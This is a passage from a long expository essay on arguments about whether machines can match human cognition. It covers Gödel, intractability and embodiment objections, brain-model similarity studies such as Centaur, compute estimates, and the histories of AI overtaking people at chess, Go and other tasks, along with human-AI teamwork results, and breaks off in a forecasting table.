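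1. Suppose a machine M produces exactly those statements of this kind that an ideal human mathematician can establish.
2. From M's program, one can construct another such statement, G, which is true if and only if M never produces G.
3. If M produces only true statements, it cannot produce G, because G would then be false. So M never produces G, and G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and so establish G.
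5. M therefore fails to match the mathematician, and the same reasoning applies to every other machine.

The mathematics is sound, but the fourth step assumes that the mathematician knows M is free of error. Since M supposedly matches the mathematician, the mathematician would have to know that their own mathematical reasoning never goes wrong. People are not justified in being that confident. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction.

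Without knowing that M makes no mistakes, the mathematician can prove only that if M makes none, G is true. A machine can prove this too. If people decide to trust M and accept G, engineers can add G to M as a new axiom. The stronger machine will have an unprovable statement of its own, but nobody has shown that people can continue this process further than machines can.

One could restrict the argument to an ideal mathematician who never errs, but then it no longer applies to any real person. A machine might be unable to establish some statement that this ideal mathematician could, and still outperform every living mathematician on the problems they work on.

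Penrose allows that thought may be computational in some sense, but not in a way an ordinary computer could reproduce (Guerzhoy, 2026, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*). If he is right, the brain must use physical processes that no ordinary computer can simulate. He looked for these processes in quantum physics but did not persuade most neuroscientists.

### Whether learning to act like a person takes too long

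A task can be possible in principle but take longer than the age of the universe to complete. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, n. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps would take 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n steps would take about 10^30.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, set out to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They accept that thought is a form of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has flawless examples of what people do in various situations and can use any learning method, even one that nobody has invented yet. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a set limit, such that

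Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The situation s is described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time and A must do slightly better. The required margin, ε(n), may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of n. Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that is not negligible.

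The proof relies on another problem, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. In this problem, each example pairs a string of bits with one further bit. Either a short, fast program predicts the further bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A score clearly above 50% would show that a perfect program exists, and repeated scores near 50% would show that none does. The method would therefore solve the problem quickly, which is impossible on standard assumptions, so no such method can exist.

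Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that will prove very different from a person under strict tests.

The proof has a gap because Hirahara's examples need not resemble human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, shows that the contradiction arises only if Ingenia's method works on every distribution that a fast program can sample from. Some of these distributions are unlearnable, such as the outputs of a cryptographic function designed to look random. But human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For instance, people's chess moves nearly always obey the rules.

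Guerzhoy also substitutes other tasks for human behaviour in the proof. The same reasoning would imply that it is intractable to learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which neural networks learned to do years ago. It would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. The proof therefore cannot establish anything about human behaviour in particular.

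The general mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the worst cases are. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is hard in general, but if the cities lie on a circle, the shortest route is to follow the circle. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a blog post, goes further and argues that AI and other advances have already provided most of the practical benefits that a fast method for all such problems would bring, without breaking cryptographic codes.

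The proof might be repaired by finding human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can carry out complicated algorithms, perhaps including cryptographic ones. But human working memory is small, so they usually need pen and paper, and a learner that sees the written steps has a much easier problem. The training data may also contain computer code for the same algorithm. Guerzhoy leaves open whether the proof can be repaired this way, and does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

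Even a complete proof would concern human-like behaviour, which is not the same as equal ability. The chess program Stockfish could fail a test of whether it chooses the moves a person would and still beat every human player. Van Rooij and colleagues may be right that strict tests will keep finding differences between AI and people, but some of those differences could be in the machine's favour.

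Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim of intractability in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an objection based on the existence of humans, since a physical process on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings were intractable, either the standard assumptions about hard problems would be wrong or an exponentially unlikely event would have happened here. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the assumptions.

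This argument counts against the claim that no physical process could produce human intelligence in a reasonable time. It counts less against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not learn from recordings of human behaviour. The problem Shulman and Bostrom raised about Chalmers's evolutionary argument also applies here.

### Bodies, skills and intentions

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known argument from embodiment in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He was criticizing the AI of the time, which relied on facts and rules written by programmers. Dreyfus argued that skilled people seldom follow explicit rules, and that they notice what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and a culture. If programmers tried to write down this background too, he argued, each rule would need further rules about when to apply it, and these would need rules of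 their own.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor later gave a related argument about relevance. In principle, any of a person's beliefs might bear on any other. Someone who hears that a bridge has closed changes their route to work but does not reconsider the capital of France. Checking every belief against every new fact would take too long. Guerzhoy notes, however, that Fodor did not claim that people always solve this problem exactly. A machine that made about as many mistakes of relevance as people do would match them.

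Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, but the leading systems of 2026 do not depend on them. A neural network learns many unstated regularities from examples. Dreyfus later recognised this advantage, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had similar needs and a similar body.

Awret's *Introduction* (2012) reports that Francis Heylighen, a commentator on Chalmers's paper, regards the brain as inseparable from its immediate environment and thinks nobody can simulate senses that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years. Another commentator, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, argues that the brain does not compute at all. Even if she is right, a computer might still perform as well as a brain. An autopilot, for example, can keep an aircraft level even though a bird's wing does not compute.

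Landgrebe and Smith now base an argument on practical intelligence, which they describe as a capacity that works below consciousness and underlies cognitive intelligence. They believe that no suitable training data for it could ever exist. Riding a bicycle shows why this is plausible, because cyclists can hardly describe how they balance, and a library of books about cycling would not teach anyone to ride.

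But a learner that can practise a skill does not need a description of it. A robot can record its position and speed, try small corrections, and keep those that prevent a fall. Practice is slower and more expensive than training on text, since falls take time and damage machines. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress at physical skills than to think machines cannot learn them. Giving an AI a robotic body, as Chalmers suggests, would answer part of the objection. Rapaport considers raising an AI among people from "childhood", an idea he takes from Alan Turing.

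How much a machine's lack of bodily skill matters for general ability depends on whether thinking needs such skill. People who are born blind or without limbs still learn to speak and reason, so no particular sense or limb seems essential. But they still have bodies, and they get hungry, feel pain and depend on other people. If social judgement requires such experiences, a machine without them would have a serious gap even in purely cognitive work.

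Landgrebe and Smith make a similar objection from agency. They argue that speakers form and interpret remarks in light of their own intentions, which change from moment to moment, so no mathematical model could predict a conversation. Rapaport asks why a machine would need to predict it. People cannot foresee how a conversation will go, and they take part by responding to each remark and asking for clarification when they have misunderstood. Whether a machine has intentions of its own matters to its ability only if lacking them makes its replies worse.

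### What each argument would rule out

Ozkirli (2025) argues in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* that complexity may prevent scientists from finding robust links between brain measurements and behaviour. This would hinder anyone using such links to copy the brain, but not someone training a network to do the same tasks.

| Argument | What it would rule out if sound | What would count against it |
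|---|---|---|
| Limits on mapping brain to behaviour | Mechanistic replication that relies on such maps | Brain measurements that reliably predict complex behaviour |
| Complex systems | Complete models of the brain, and equal performance only if performance requires such a model | A machine that handles new situations as well as people do through years of open-ended work |
| Gödel's theorem | A computer that matches an ideal, error-free mathematician | Evidence that even careful mathematicians cannot avoid inconsistent beliefs |
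| Intractable learning | Human-like behaviour learned from examples with practical resources | A trained system that strict tests cannot tell from a person, even in complex situations |
| Dreyfus on rules | Equal performance by programs that follow explicit rules | A rule-based program with broad common sense |
| Practical intelligence | Equal performance by machines at skills that people cannot describe | A robot that learns an unfamiliar manual trade as fast as an apprentice |

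A machine could also do excellent work in a style that no person would use. It would then pass the test for complex systems and fail the one for intractable learning, but it would still match human general ability.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that flaws in particular tests of AI do not prove their thesis, because it covers every machine that anyone will ever build. A single machine with the full range of human abilities would refute it. Failures are much weaker evidence, since a machine that fails today may only need a better design.

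## Comparisons of AI systems with the brain and human thought

Several of these objections matter much less if a machine can match people without working like a brain, and existing AI systems provide evidence about that. Engineers have borrowed from neuroscience. For example, convolutional networks, which led image recognition in the 2010s, scan a picture with many small detectors, an idea partly drawn from recordings of the visual cortex in cats. If AI had advanced mainly by copying more of the brain, the most able systems should also be the most brain-like. Researchers can check this by comparing activity in a brain and in a model while both process the same picture or sentence.

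### How researchers measure similarity

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared over 600 vision models with recordings from monkeys and people. Their procedure is typical:

1. Show the animal or person a set of images and record the response in one region of the visual system.
2. Run the same images through the model and record the activity in one of its layers.
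3. Using some of the images, fit a mapping that turns the model's activity into a prediction of the brain's response.
4. Apply the mapping to the remaining images and compare the predictions with the recordings.

The mapping is usually linear. It predicts the response to an image x as

ŷ(x) = W·z(x) + b

where z(x) lists the activity of the model's units, W gives each unit a weight and b is a constant. The fit chooses W and b to make

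Σ (y(x) − ŷ(x))² + α‖W‖²

as small as possible, where y(x) is the recorded response and α is a positive number. The first part is the prediction error. The second part penalises large weights, because a mapping with thousands of weights and only a few hundred images could otherwise fit every accident in the recordings and then fail on new images.

The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to the new images, adjusted for noise. Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same image, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. If noise limits the correlation to 0.8 and a model reaches 0.4, its adjusted score is 0.5.

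To compare language models with the brain, researchers scan people with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, as they listen to stories or read sentences. The model processes the same words. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) applies this method to language models that specialise in six domains. It reports that the specialised models better matched the brain systems that handle their domains.

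A high score shows that the model's activity contains the information needed to predict the brain's response, but not that the two systems produce that information in the same way. A model can predict the brain's response because both respond to the same features of a picture, even if they process those features differently. Similarly, ice cream sales can predict attendance at a swimming pool because both depend on the weather.

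The score also depends on the brain data. Gokce and colleagues found that fitting on more pairs of images and responses raised scores more than training the model further did. With the same linear method, average scores ranged from 0.80 on one set of monkey recordings to 0.25 on one set of human scalp recordings. A low score may therefore mean only that the recordings are scarce or noisy.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models match a person's brain as well as another person's brain does, using fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second video clips. With a linear mapping, the best of the 47 models met or exceeded this standard in almost every visual region. However, the comparison favors the models, because a recording of a second person contains noise and a model's activity does not. Models with very different designs and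 training also received nearly the same scores, so the scores could not show which of them, if any, worked like the brain.

Höfling and colleagues then tried a stricter test. Each visual region resembles some regions more than others, and this similarity profile is very stable from person to person. If region A in one brain has a similarity of 0.6 to region B and 0.2 to region C in another brain, a model layer that corresponds to region A should show about the same contrast. Even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce these profiles.

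### Accuracy and likeness in vision

In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only on tasks such as recognising objects had units that responded to images much as neurons do in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that monkeys use to recognise objects. For several years, more accurate networks also predicted these neurons' responses better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that this trend reversed once networks passed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. At that accuracy, the best-matching networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and this share fell as accuracy rose further.

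Linsley and colleagues found a similar pattern in hundreds of publicly available networks. On a version of ImageNet for which other researchers had measured human accuracy, 111 of these networks performed at human level and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 (2023), matched the monkey neurons no better than MobileNetV3 (2019), a small network for mobile phones.

To find out why, the researchers used an online game in which people highlighted the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object. They compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. The agreement fell sharply among the most accurate networks, which relied more on background textures and even on watermarks. Watermarks can help identify objects in web photographs, but they don't help a monkey find fruit. However, when researchers trained networks to rely on the parts that people had highlighted,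 the networks made more human-like decisions and better predicted the activity of the monkey neurons.

Across eight datasets, Gokce and colleagues found that networks' similarity to the brain rose with training and then levelled off, whereas Linsley and colleagues found that it eventually declined. The results may differ because Gokce and colleagues averaged over many brain regions and types of recording, while Linsley and colleagues concentrated on one region and on the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy. In both studies, similarity and accuracy rose together at first, which suggests that some visual problems have few good solutions. The latest gains in accuracy brought little or no further similarity. When Gokce and colleagues trained one network partly on brain recordings, its average similarity score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, but its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

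Imitating the brain seems to help most when training data are scarce. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored high on similarity after very little training. Transformers, the general-purpose networks behind current language models, started well behind, but some overtook it with enough training. Linsley and colleagues attribute recent progress in AI almost entirely to larger networks and more data. The transformer made this growth easier because it suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, an engineering advantage that has little to do with biology.

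### Language models and human reading

As language models have improved, they have also become less like people in one respect. A language model gives each possible next word a probability p, and the word's surprisal is −log₂ p. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People spend longer on words with high surprisal, so if a model's probabilities matched a reader's expectations, they should predict how long the reader's eyes rest on each word.

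Early studies found that language models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting human reading times. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 13 models from two families and found that those better at predicting text were worse at predicting reading times. For example, the larger models underestimated how long people would spend on names, perhaps because they had memorised so many passages. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) found that most models fitted human readers best after training on about two billion tokens (words or parts of words), far fewer than the trillions developers use to train current models.

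Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, think the divergence arises because reading times mainly reflect how common a word is and how often it follows the word or two before it. The eyes usually rest on a word for less than 250 milliseconds, so they have to prepare to move on before the brain has fully worked out how the word fits the sentence. Michaelov and Levy tested this on eye movements from 470 readers. Language models matched the reading times best at about the stage of training when their predictions most resembled simple counts of words and short word sequences. If this explanation is right, the divergence is weak evidence about comprehension as a whole, because reading times depend mostly on a fast and shallow part of it.

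The evidence from brain recordings is less clear. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes research in which larger language models matched brain activity better. But larger models also have more units that can be matched to brain activity, and in one study the advantage shrank or reversed once researchers controlled for this. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) finds that models with three billion parameters, which is small by current standards, match the results of larger ones.

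### Centaur, a model trained to predict people

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, covering over 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. The resulting model, Centaur, leaves Llama's parameters unchanged and adds 0.15% more. Training took about five days on one chip.

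The researchers kept back data from 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur gave the choices these people made a (geometric) average probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the psychological models in all but one of the experiments in this comparison. It also predicted people's behaviour better than Llama did in several tasks outside its training data, including a test of logical reasoning.

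Centaur's internal activity predicted fMRI recordings better than Llama's did, although Binz and colleagues had not trained Centaur on brain data. In one of the two datasets, where people read short sentences, the correlation rose by only 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013).

Predicting one choice at a time is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose a gambler plays the left-hand machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then plays the right-hand machine 50 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a program that followed this rule would never switch machines.

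Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play gambling tasks by itself, feeding its own choices back into it. In one task, when the better machine changed, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. In a second task, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had simulated the same kind of task and found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. A model can evidently match people's average earnings without producing a humanlike sequence of choices.

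Other critics doubt that Centaur understands its instructions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) reports that Centaur still did much better than the psychological models after crucial information was removed from the instructions. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) reports that when the instructions were replaced with an order to always choose J, Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the psychological models in all four tasks tested. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns. However, the rest of the text still described what participants had done, so a good predictor had reason to disregard the order. Centaur also did best with the original text, so it makes some use of the context.

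The more basic criticism is that even perfect prediction would not show a shared mechanism. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, point out that people can hold only about three or four items in working memory, while Centaur has access to the whole session. People also learn from each result, but Centaur's parameters stay fixed during a task. In one task, they gave other language models a description of how the rewards worked. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, without any training on human choices, though the two measures are not strictly comparable.

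Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, also object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thought. In their tests, its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. These differences are good reasons not to treat Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they are not evidence that it is less able than a person, because a memory without human limits is an advantage in most work.

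### Emulating whole brains

Brain emulation is the most direct attempt to replicate the brain's mechanisms. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections and building computer models of them.

In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In 2024, researchers connected a simulation of 136 of these neurons to a simulated body, which zigzagged towards an attractive target as real worms do. That year, a large collaboration also published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the brain emulation report, and colleagues turned this diagram into a simple simulation. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation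 correctly predicted many of the other neurons that a fly uses to start feeding.

Mammalian brains are much harder to map and simulate than a fly's. A detailed map from 2025 covers about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A wiring diagram is also not enough to reproduce a brain, because it does not fully show how strongly one neuron affects another or how experience changes the connections. Shiu's fly simulation gives every neuron the same basic properties and varies only the connections. That was enough to trace a feeding circuit, but it is far from reproducing everything a fly does. The AI systems that write software and prove theorems did not depend on these maps.

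### How much computation a brain performs

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating how much computing power a machine would need to do what a brain does. The estimates are in FLOP/s, or basic arithmetic operations per second.

- **Modelling the mechanism.** Count the signals that pass between neurons and estimate the arithmetic needed for each.
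- **Scaling up from a part.** Take a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain.
- **Physical limits.** Use the brain's energy supply to calculate the most computation it could possibly perform.
- **Communication.** Use the amount of information that travels between neurons as a guide to how much the brain computes.

The first method shows why the estimates vary so much. A brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If modeling each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandfold range.

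In a summary for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith wrote that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain. He put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. A single leading AI chip from 2023 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s at the low precision common in AI. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, the hardware to run a system as able as a person is already cheap. But the estimate assumes the right software, which may take vastly more computation to find than to run. The estimate also covers only task performance, and faithfully simulating the brain's cells could take much more computation.

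### Ability without likeness

The third of the five premises is that people can build either the mechanism behind a cognitive function or a different one that performs the same function. Most of the evidence from AI supports the second possibility. Vision networks kept getting more accurate after they stopped becoming more similar to the brain, and some programs have become superhuman at games by playing against themselves, with no human games to imitate. Slow progress in brain emulation is therefore a poor reason to expect machines to fall short of people. Unlike copying a person, training larger networks has also been an extendible method so far.

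The drawback is that a machine that works differently from a person may lack abilities a person would have, as aircraft lack some that birds have, so human abilities are weaker evidence of what else the machine can do. A network that recognises fish partly by the watermarks on photographs may do better than people on ImageNet but fail to recognise fish on a riverbank, where a person with the same score would have no trouble.

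## How machines overtook people at single tasks

A machine's likeness to the brain is a poor guide to its abilities, so its record at tasks matters more. If replicating human cognitive functions leads to surpassing them, then at each task a machine should start out worse than people, become a useful aid to them, and eventually do better without them. A few tasks have histories long enough to check this.

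### From beginner to champion

The first program to play English draughts, or checkers, ran in 1951. In 1956 Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated on television a program that could beat novices, and by 1962 it had beaten a man who later became champion of Connecticut. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer, and Chinook took the title.

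*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* estimates that machines took more than 33 years to go from beginner to top human level at the game. AI Impacts, the research group that published it, studies AI progress and has also estimated this interval for several other tasks.

| Task | Measure | Beginner level | Top human level | Time between | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
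| Draughts | Results against people | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | Over 33 years | Chinook never won a completed match against Tinsley, and most of the dates come from Wikipedia |
| Chess | Elo rating | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years | The 1957 rating has no known source |
| Go | Human ranks, then match results | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years | Early programs rarely played in human tournaments |
| StarCraft | Results against people | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 years | The program reached a high professional level, not clearly a superhuman one |
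| ImageNet | Photographs labelled correctly within five guesses | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | The human levels come from five volunteers and one trained annotator |

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, in May 2017, but they played only three games, too few to show who would win over a hundred. To date when machines overtook the best human players, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore also uses a later result, in which an October 2017 version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. In the usual rating model, the October version's odds of beating Ke equal its odds against the May version multiplied by the May version's odds against Ke. If the May version's odds against Ke had been only 11 to 89, the October version's would have been (89/11) × (11/89) = 1, an even match. The May version won all three games against Ke, so its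 odds were very probably better than that, which would make the October version stronger than Ke.

StarCraft, a video game in which players build up and command armies in real time, is a harder case. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in December 2018, but Komincz seems to have ranked about 13th on that year's championship circuit (Korzekwa, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*). Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won because it could control its armies faster and more accurately than any person, which Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers mostly correct. DeepMind later limited AlphaStar to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move a camera around the map as people do. According to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, it then did better than 99.8% of players.

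The human range on ImageNet, which machines crossed in three years, is much narrower than the range in games, which took them decades. The untrained volunteers had a median accuracy of 81% and the trained annotator was right 94.9% of the time, whereas a chess beginner would hardly ever beat a world champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) notes that machines had first needed over 14 years to reach the volunteers' level.

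The lead in 2015 was also small, with an error rate of 4.5% for the best network and 5.1% for the human annotator. The annotator had labelled only 1,500 pictures, so the standard error of the human figure is about 0.6 percentage points, as large as the lead. Later networks did better, but AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people still outperformed object recognition models in real-world use. It attributed this partly to test collections that did not control for each picture's difficulty.

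These intervals are poor predictors of how long the next task will take, because they depend heavily on whose performance marks the start and the finish, and on whether anyone was trying to build the machine in the meantime.

### Chess after machines passed the best players

Chess has the best record of what happens after machines pass people. Its Elo ratings predict a player's average score against an opponent from the difference between their ratings, d:

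E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 200 points above their opponent should score about 76%. Beginners are rated around 800, and the highest human rating as of 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates chess programs overtaking the best human players to 2006, when Rybka reached a rating of 2902. The human record at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851, so Rybka's expected score against Kasparov at his peak was about 57%. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match is not enough to show that it was the stronger player overall.

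By July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, which gave it an expected score of about 98% against the 2006 version of Rybka. The best programs gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. The 43-point figure depends on the doubtful rating for 1957, and ratings from games between programs are only roughly comparable with human ones. Still, nothing suggests that progress slowed as machines passed the best human players.

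This is good evidence that, for one task, the human level is not the upper limit. Draughts does have an upper limit. In 2007, 13 years after Chinook took the title, a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer used computers to prove that either side can force a draw from the starting position. Programs could then improve only by beating weaker opponents more reliably.

### How human-plus-engine teams lost their edge

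In some of these tasks, the predicted middle stage, in which the machine aids people, barely existed. A program that plays like a beginner is no use to a champion, and Go programs went from first beating a professional without a handicap to beating the top-ranked player in under two years. The middle stage lasted longer in chess.

In 1998 Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. As Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Teams that included a person did better than the strongest computers playing alone. The winners, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers, beat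 grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at directing the machines and comparing their suggestions.

Teams of people and engines still had an edge in 2014, when they won 53 games in another freestyle tournament and engines alone won 42, according to Kevin Kelly's *The Inevitable* (2016). That edge shrank as engines improved, until a person could add little. Correspondence chess lets players consult engines for days over each move, and by the early 2020s nearly all games at its highest level ended in draws.

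A simple calculation shows why this kind of collaboration between a person and a machine tends to end. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and a person can overrule it. The person catches 60% of the machine's mistakes but also overrules 10% of its correct answers. The table gives the results for 1,000 questions.

| Accuracy of the machine alone | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy of the team |
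|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 180 | 70 | 81% |
| 80% | 120 | 80 | 84% |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 87% |
| 99% | 6 | 99 | 89.7% |

The person's judgement is equally good in every row. It improves the result when the machine's accuracy is below about 86% and worsens it above that, because the person then has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to wrongly overrule. When the machine is right 99% of the time, a person who catches 60% of its mistakes improves the result only if they overrule fewer than one in 165 of its correct answers.

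### Experiments on joint work

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) collected the experimental evidence on such teams in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They covered 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. For each comparison they calculated an effect size, Hedges' g, which is roughly

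g = (average of the team − average of the better party alone) / standard deviation

Across 370 comparisons, teams of people and AI did somewhat worse on average than the better of the two alone, with a difference of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The teams did better than people alone, by 0.64 on the same scale, so someone who compared only people with and without AI would have concluded that joint work was a success.

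Adding AI helped when people were better at the task than the AI (an effect size of 0.46), but adding people hurt when the AI was better (−0.54). In one experiment on recognising birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at noticing when to trust it.

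Most of these experiments used AI systems much weaker than those of 2026, and about nine in ten of the comparisons involved making decisions. For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, the average effect was slightly positive, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had too few cases to be confident that it was real.

Experiments with chatbots have found similar problems. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

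*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reported an even larger loss among the general public. Chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when researchers gave them descriptions of medical problems directly. When nearly 1,300 people played the patient and consulted the same chatbots, those people identified a relevant condition in under 35% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Users left out important details and did not always accept correct suggestions. Part of this loss came from the conversation rather than a lack of knowledge, so better-designed systems might avoid that part.

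Results for people working with AI are more favourable in office work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it.

### Breast cancer screening

Medicine also offers one of the best examples of a machine that still extends human ability. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist each, and those with the highest scores went to two.

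Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference was not statistically significant. The rate of these cancers matters because a screening programme could also raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Interim results had shown that radiologists had 44% fewer mammograms to read with AI.

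The trial compared radiologists working with and without AI, and it showed that the AI helped them. It had no group in which the AI made the decisions alone, so it did not show whether radiologists using AI do better than the AI by itself. In screening as a whole the AI is still an aid, because a radiologist makes every decision to call a woman back, but it replaced the second reader for most of the women.

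### Forecasting

Professional forecasters of world events have gone through the whole sequence in about two years. They assign probabilities to questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether a company will file to go public by a certain date. The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between a team of ten professionals and a team of ten AI programs, or bots. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions and hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots cannot copy them.

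On a yes-or-no question, the score of the bot team against the professionals is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the professionals said 80% and the bots said 65.5%, the bots score −20. At 79.8% they score about −0.26. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for six seasons.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
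|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
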